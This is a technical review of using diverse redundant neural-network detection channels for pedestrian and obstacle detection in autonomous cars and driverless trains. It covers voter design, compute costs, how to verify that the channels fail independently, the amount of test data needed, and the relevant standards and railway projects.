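The figures for three networks need some caution. One table gives a reliability of 92.7% when all three are compromised but 88.2% when only one is, which makes no sense. The formula for three networks in the same condition appears to contain an extra factor of p. Without it, the reliability of three intact networks would drop from the published 98.9% to about 94%, barely above the 93.7% for one intact network. The correction strengthens the case for two networks, provided that skipping a decision is safe.

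Reloading repairs damaged memory and may remove an intruder. It also restores every error the network learned in training, so it cannot help when the intact network misses a child.

### The voter as a shared component

Every channel's output passes through the voter, so a fault there can make the system fail despite the diversity of the channels. If the voter wrongly discards one pedestrian in 1,000, the system will miss at least one in 1,000, however many detectors it has. Wen, Mendonça and colleagues assume in both of their studies that the voter never fails.

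A voter is usually much simpler than a neural network, and it always gives the same output for the same input. Engineers can therefore run it in lockstep, which they cannot do with the diverse detectors. Lockstep protects the voter against random hardware faults but not against design mistakes.

It is easy to make a mistake when setting the limit for matching boxes. In the 2024 driving study, two detections counted as the same object only if they had identical labels and an IoU above 0.8. If two boxes around a pedestrian are the same size, 40 pixels wide and offset sideways by just 5 pixels, their IoU is 0.78. A voter with this limit would treat them as different objects, and if no third box matched either of them, the majority rule would discard a person whom several channels had found. With a very low limit, the voter may instead match boxes around different people, for example when one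 channel finds only a parent and the other finds only the child next to them.

The channels also have to describe the same moment. If one channel's image is a tenth of a second older than the other's, a pedestrian crossing at 1.5 metres per second moves 15 centimetres between the two images. For a pedestrian half a metre wide whose box is 40 pixels wide, that is a shift of about 12 pixels, which reduces the IoU between two perfect boxes to 0.54. The voter needs each image's capture time and a rule for what to do if one channel's output is late.

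Developers can avoid matching boxes between channels by combining braking decisions instead. Each channel independently determines whether the vehicle has to brake, and the voter triggers braking if either output is yes. With only two yes-or-no inputs, this voter is far easier to check than one that matches boxes. It can't confirm that both channels have detected the same object, but this hardly matters for an emergency stop. The disadvantage is that each channel needs its own program to predict collisions, because a shared program would be another common cause of failure.

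### What redundancy costs to run

Few published studies measure how much computing time, delay and energy use several detectors add. Neither Jaß and Thomas nor Wen, Mendonça and colleagues measured these. CSIRO's *Homogeneous Redundancy*, a design guide from Australia's national science agency, lists the expense of running extra components and the time they need to reach a consensus as the main drawbacks. It gives Tesla's driving computer, which compares the decisions of two AI chips, as an example of the approach.

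If a detector needs 30 milliseconds per image, running three in turn on one chip takes 90 milliseconds and cuts the maximum rate from 33 images per second to 11. In the additional 60 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h travels about 0.8 metres further before it can react. Running the detectors in parallel on three chips reduces the delay to that of the slowest detector plus the voter, but the vehicle has to carry and cool the extra hardware. Either way, three detectors process each image, so the energy per image roughly triples.

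The Barcelona software runs all its copies on one graphics chip, but would need three parallel computing units to run at full speed. Sharing a chip saves hardware but makes the copies less independent. *A software-only approach to enable diverse redundancy on Intel GPUs* points out that high-performance graphics chips have no built-in way to stop one fault from causing the same error in both runs, so developers have to provide this in software.

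*Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems* describes an arrangement that needs less computation, in which two copies of the driving software take turns processing the incoming sensor data. Successive images show nearly the same scene but differ in most of their bits, so a hardware fault should affect the copies differently. Together, the copies process no more images than one copy would. However, each copy receives only every second image, and both will tend to fail to detect the same people because they run the same software.

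If hardware faults are the only concern, developers can duplicate less. *ESupNNet* (2026) puts the additional resources for full triplication at more than double those of a single network, and describes earlier work that triplicated only the most critical layers. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) is more selective, storing three copies of only the most important weights. Choosing the largest weights increased memory use by 16% or 21%, depending on the network, while choosing those that contribute most to the output increased it by only 1%. Storing three copies of every weight would increase it by 200%. These savings apply only to protection against damaged weights, because the extra copies repeat what the network has already learned.

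Protecting against learned errors requires a channel that works differently, but that channel need not be another large network. The lidar rules in Perception Simplex, for example, do not need a graphics chip.

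## Verifying that the diversity is real

A developer who presents two diverse detection channels to a safety assessor claims that the team built them differently and that they fail on different inputs. The first claim does not guarantee the second, because two networks with different architectures, training images and inference frameworks may still both miss a child behind a car's bumper. Documents and laboratory tests can support the first claim. The second is harder to support because it requires counting failures, and good detectors seldom fail.

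### Evidence that the channels are built differently

The simplest evidence is an inventory of everything each channel depends on, from the camera to the annotators' instructions. Developers record version numbers and mark each item that appears in both channels' lists. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) gives a short hardware inventory for an unstaffed freight train. The train's two obstacle detection channels have different cameras, separate processor boards, power supplies and wiring, and no communication link between them. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing.

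An inventory needs to cover what is inside each product, not just its name. ExecuTorch and LiteRT, for example, are two frameworks with very similar kernels. An inventory also omits any shared factor that nobody knows about. If two annotation companies both tend to skip half-hidden people, the inventory will list both companies but not this common cause.

Fault injection can check the inventory. Testers plant a known fault in one layer and record which channels change their output. If they make channel 1's image-resizing routine swap red and blue, and the boxes from channel 2 also change, the channels share that routine, even if the inventory lists two separate ones. Fault injection can also show whether the second channel helps. A wrong constant in channel 1's framework should make that channel miss pedestrians, but channel 2 should still detect them and the vehicle should still brake.

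Fault injection covers only faults that testers think of and know how to plant. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that its known limitations may also apply to autonomous vehicles. If a team plants 1,000 faults in a framework and the second channel compensates for every one, the team learns a lot about the framework but nothing about the training labels. A labelling fault takes longer to plant, because the team has to delete, say, the boxes around half-hidden people and then retrain the networks. This may be the more useful experiment for detectors, since it imitates a mistake that annotators plausibly make.

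### Evidence that the channels fail differently

The most direct evidence of diversity is a count of the objects that both channels miss in labelled images. Testers should split the count by scene condition, because an average can hide a condition in which the second channel hardly helps. Suppose both channels miss the same 30 of 10,000 pedestrians, or 0.3%. If 20 of those 30 are among the 200 pedestrians filmed at night in the rain, the joint miss rate is 10% in those conditions and about 0.1% elsewhere.

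Splitting the results by condition requires images tagged with those conditions. In *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks*, the 7,019 images from a Norwegian railway line have tags for weather, lighting and time of day. The 8,500 images from a public dataset have no such tags, so the researchers left them out of the test set and tested on only one line.

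Each split also leaves fewer failures to count. A channel that misses 2% of people in some condition will miss about four out of 200, too few to estimate a correlation. If the annotators skipped the same people as both channels, those joint misses are not counted.

Because failures are rare, Gleirscher and colleagues also compare how the channels reach their answers. For each test image, an algorithm finds the pixels essential to each channel's answer and marks them in a grid. A chi-squared test, which checks whether two variables are related, then compares the two channels' grids. If the test finds a relationship, the developers retrain the network on other data or change its structure. If it finds none, Gleirscher and colleagues treat the channels' misses as independent and multiply their error rates.

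This last step is hard to justify. Two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so they would probably fail the test. Conversely, one channel might rely on a person's head and the other on the legs, yet both might miss the person in poor light. A chi-squared test can also miss a weak relationship in a small sample. Comparing image features is therefore better for finding a suspicious resemblance than for ruling one out.

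*safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025), a talk about a German research project on driverless regional trains, describes a test of which visual concepts affected a network's "obstacle" class. The concepts "vehicle on rail" and "human on rail" had identical scores, which Zeller takes as a sign that the class depends on a context common to both. Two channels that both depended on an obstacle's surroundings might both perform poorly when those surroundings are unusual. The project also calculated the IoU between the real track and the pixels that most influenced a track-finding network. Developers could use the same calculation to compare two channels.

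Vehicles in service can log every disagreement between their channels without anyone labelling the images first. A long log can reveal conditions in which one channel often fails. But it never includes an object that both channels miss, because the channels agree when neither reports anything.

Suppose a vehicle passes 10,000 pedestrians. Both channels find 9,700 of them, each finds another 100 alone, and both miss the remaining 100. The log contains 200 disagreements. An engineer who assumes the channels fail independently would calculate that each finds 9,700 of the 9,800 people the other finds, or about 99%, and conclude that both missed about one person. The true number is 100, but the log would be the same if both channels had missed only one.

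To find joint misses, developers need information from outside the two channels. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) mentions "shadow mode", in which the detectors run during normal operation, as a way to test under real conditions. If a human is driving and brakes suddenly when neither channel has reported anything, both channels may have missed something. Developers can also check recordings from before a late detection. If neither channel detects a child until the child is 8 metres away, the earlier images show how long both missed the child. These methods still can't find a person whom neither channel ever detects and for whom nobody brakes.

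Operating experience is also limited. Europe's Rail's *Results of automatically stabling* (2026) covers 49 driverless runs on a Dutch line in 2025, totalling about 392 km and 9 hours 45 minutes, mostly in daylight and in dry or mildly wet weather. Even if no dangerous misses occurred, so short a trial could show with 95% confidence only that they happen less than once in about three hours. Gleirscher and colleagues use a tolerable rate of once in 10 million hours for freight trains.

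### How much data a proof of independence takes

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* calculates how many labelled images are needed to show that a self-driving car's perception is safe enough. It starts from the death rate in German traffic in 2019, about one per 250 million kilometres. In the scenario that needs the least data, automated cars must be ten times safer than human drivers, and perception errors may cause half of the remaining deaths. A fatal perception error may then occur only once in 5 billion kilometres.

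If the probability of an error is p per kilometre, the probability of no errors in n kilometres is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. To show with 95% confidence that errors are rarer than once in 5 billion kilometres, testers therefore need about 15 billion kilometres without an error. With one labelled image every 10 metres, they would need 1.5 trillion images. At five minutes per image and the German minimum wage, labelling them would cost €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's gross domestic product in 2019.

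Two independent channels would require far less testing. For both to fail together once in 5 billion kilometres, each may fail once in about 70,700 kilometres, the square root of 5 billion. Testing one channel takes about 261,000 kilometres, which is more than three times 70,700 because each test needs a confidence above 95% for the pair to reach 95%. Both tests together need 52.2 million images, 28,712 times fewer than the direct test.

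With an error correlation of 0.01, about one in 100 failures of one channel is also a failure of the other. Each channel must then fail no more than once in 50 million kilometres, so the required data falls by at most a factor of 100. Separate test sets and the higher confidence reduce this factor to about 41.

| What the testers show | Images needed, best case | Labelling cost |
|---|---|---|
| The whole system is safe enough, tested directly | 1.5 trillion | €1.16 trillion |
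| Each of two channels is good enough, if they are independent | 52.2 million | about €40 million |
| Each of two channels is good enough, if their error correlation is 0.01 | 36.9 billion | about €29 billion |

A third channel with equally weak correlations would raise the factor from 100 to about 1,000 before the corrections, but that would still leave more than a billion images.

The factor of 28,712 also depends on the arbitrary choice to count two failures as simultaneous if they happen in the same kilometre. If they had to happen in the same image, with 100 images per kilometre, the factor would be ten times larger for the same detectors. The factor of 100 does not depend on this choice, because it comes from the correlation alone.

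The testers would also have to prove that the correlation between the channels' failures is low enough. To give most of the benefit of independence, the correlation must be no higher than about the failure probability of one channel, here 1/70,700, or 0.000014. The uncertainty of a measured correlation shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so reducing it to 1/70,700 takes about 70,700² observations, multiplied by at least 2.7 for statistical confidence. With one observation per kilometre, that is about 13.5 billion kilometres, nearly as much as the direct test.

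In 15 billion kilometres, two independent channels would each fail about 212,000 times but would fail together only about three times. A correlation of 0.000014 between their failures would raise the number of joint failures to about six. These few joint failures are the only evidence about the correlation, and they are as rare as failures of the whole system because they are the same events.

### Which arguments remain open

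Developers can claim a smaller benefit than independence would give. To show with 95% confidence that channel 2 misses fewer than one in 20 of the pedestrians that channel 1 misses, they need about 60 independent misses by channel 1, and channel 2 must detect all 60 pedestrians. If channel 1 misses 1% of pedestrians, this takes about 6,000 labelled pedestrians, which is easily affordable. Developers could then claim that the pair misses less than a twentieth as many pedestrians as channel 1 alone, but only in conditions like those of the test.

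Passing such a test is the harder part. With an error correlation of 0.6, channel 2 would miss about 36 of the 60 people.

A different safety target can also make direct testing possible. The safe.trAIn project aims for a system that is overall as good as a human driver. Because regional trains rarely meet obstacles, the project set its limit per encounter instead of per hour or kilometre, and allows the system to miss at most 1% of obstacles. About 300 independent encounters without a miss would show this with 95% confidence. Testers could run the complete system without assuming anything about how its channels' errors correlate. However, the encounters have to represent the obstacles, weather and light that trains meet in service, so 300 tests with dummies on a test track in summer would not be enough.

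An assessor can also accept a calculation instead of a count, as with the fixed lidar rules in Perception Simplex. The assessor then has to check the calculation and the software, and whether the vehicle stays within the conditions the calculation assumes, such as clear air.

If developers can't remove a common cause, the system may be able to recognise it and stop. In the design by Gleirscher and colleagues, bad weather remains a shared cause because both channels use cameras. Fog produces a series of identical images without recognisable shapes, while images of snow or a sandstorm resemble random noise. If at least one channel recognises such a pattern, the train makes an emergency stop. This works for dense fog, but in light haze the cameras might still show the nearby track clearly when a distant person is no longer visible.

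### What standards and guidance require

The 2018 edition of the vehicle standard ISO 26262 requires developers to analyse dependent failures. These include common-cause failures and cascading failures, in which the failure of one component makes another fail. Developers may divide a strict safety requirement between two components only if the analysis supports their independence, and duplicating the same software is not enough by itself. The analysis is mainly a qualitative search for shared causes, so it resembles the inventory more than a count of joint misses. It also covers only faults, so a network that runs as designed and still misses a child falls under a separate standard, ISO 21448.

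ISO/PAS 8800, a December 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, covers how to develop a safety argument for AI. According to Zeller and Schnitzer, it defines four phases: choosing and designing the AI system, specifying and collecting data, analysing safety, and verifying and validating the result. Developers gather evidence in each phase, but the document does not specify the safety requirements the AI must meet. Two developers could therefore both follow it and set very different limits for joint misses.

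The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is not limited to vehicles. It treats redundancy, ensembles and diversity as one group of control measures, which takes up about a page according to the contents list of the identical Indian edition (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024). Another measure is a supervision function that keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits. Nemko, a testing and certification company, points out that a technical report offers guidance without mandatory requirements, so developers cannot demonstrate compliance with it as they could with a standard.

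Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is meant to change that. The German standards body DIN, in its project entry *Artificial intelligence*, describes Part 1 as requirements on methods, techniques and architectures, for use with existing functional safety standards. Part 3 contains examples, and the comment period for its committee draft closed on April 11, 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*). In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on TR 5469, Ladkin (2024) calls it an open question how to verify machine-learning components in safety-critical applications at all.

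Railway standards have a similar gap. Gleirscher and colleagues point out that EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as a defence against random hardware faults, not against errors a network has learned. They therefore propose certification under ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products. EN 50716, the 2023 railway software standard, describes the challenges of AI only in general terms, in an annex.

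In more specific guidance published by the University of York, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend introducing diversity through different machine-learning development platforms, model architectures and training data, and keeping the development team separate from the testers. But they warn developers not to assume that failures will be independent, and advise them to base estimates of how correlated the failures are on experimental data where possible. Developers should weigh the benefit of diversity against the extra complexity and additional points of attack.

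The guidance warns that retraining can raise a network's average performance while introducing new errors. Developers therefore have to count joint misses again whenever they retrain either channel.

### How railway projects handled it

The risk assessment by Gleirscher and colleagues shows how heavily a safety argument can depend on independence. They assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, so a module of two independent channels misses 0.16% (0.04²). They then combine three such modules, and the train brakes unless all three report a clear track. If the modules are independent, all three miss the same obstacle in about four in a billion encounters (0.0016³). With two encounters a day, that is one dangerous miss in about 3 billion hours, a rate nearly 300 times lower than the tolerable one.

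A small correlation between the modules' misses would use up this margin. The system exceeds the tolerable rate if the other two modules also miss more than about one in 1,300 of the obstacles that one module misses. Assuming that shared misses are rarer than this is demanding, because all three modules use cameras and watch the same track, and comparing pixels cannot confirm the assumption.

The safe.trAIn project, in which Siemens took part, relied less on a single number and based its safety argument on five pillars: suitable development processes, redundancy, an understanding of why the system gives the right results, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring in operation. According to Zeller, strengths in one pillar can compensate for weaknesses in another. The architecture combines lidar and camera data and has a conventional object detector, an AI-based object detector, and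 an AI detector for pedestrians and large objects. It therefore varies the sensor, the algorithm and, to some extent, the detection concept. Zeller does not list different inference frameworks among the measures.

Zeller also quotes a 2020 guideline on testing AI, according to which the available AI frameworks "are not qualified for use" in developing safety-related systems. Engineers would normally require such approval of a tool, so its absence could be an argument for running two frameworks, but this is not equivalent to running a qualified one, particularly if the two share libraries.

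Zeller and Schnitzer list 22 concerns about AI that the project wanted to address, such as inaccurate labels, lack of robustness and unreliability in rare situations. The list does not include correlated errors between redundant detectors, and neither publication gives a measured error correlation. The project could not show that it had resolved the concern about rare situations, which would first require a way to identify them. This is a serious gap for redundancy, because two detectors are most likely to fail together in rare and difficult situations. The project also found no sufficient way to show that differences between simulated and real images are harmless, so a low correlation in a simulator would be weak evidence about a real railway.

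SAFEXPLAIN, an EU project that ran from October 2022 to September 2025, developed safety architectures for AI in cars, trains and satellites. According to *Periodic Reporting for period 1* on CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal, the architectures depend on whether machine learning only provides safety-relevant information, intervenes in managing safety, or performs the safety function itself. When the AI decides less on its own, safety depends less on proving that two networks fail differently. insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) describes a small demonstrator in which AI influences decisions but does not make them alone. Developers can replace its inference, supervision and diagnosis components.

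The railway case study tests such an architecture for detecting people and obstacles on the track and near the train doors. AIODP's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) explains that the Spanish research centre Ikerlan simulates the inputs and outputs of the algorithms to avoid buying expensive equipment. The simulation can show whether the components work together and whether the train reacts correctly when channels disagree, but not how often real detectors would miss the same person. The project also chose a single target platform, NVIDIA's Orin. If both channels run on one Orin computer, the inventory has to list the processor and much of NVIDIA's software as shared.

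SAFEXPLAIN's published methods for diversity include running one network on altered images and training networks to specialise. Aldomà and colleagues tested the second method on road signs, not on railways. Their first network was wrong on 37.5% of the signs. Adding two specialised networks, with programs that determined when to trust each one, cut this to 7.9%, but the system gave no answer for 28.0%. The share of right answers rose only from 62.5% to 64.1%, which suggests that the benefit may lie mainly in flagging possible errors. For a train, this helps only if slowing down or stopping is a safe response and does not happen too often.

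Neither project appears to have published a test of different inference frameworks as a safety measure. Different detection concepts have attracted more interest. *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026), from the French safety engineering company CLEARSY, describes a network that proposes a result, such as that the track ahead is free, and an independent controller that checks the result against fixed rules. The rules cover properties such as the track's gauge, curvature and parallel rails. Safety then depends entirely on the controller, so nobody has to prove how reliable the network is or how its errors correlate with anything. But the assessor has to check whether the rules cover the actual danger, since a person standing between the rails doesn't change the track's gauge or curvature.
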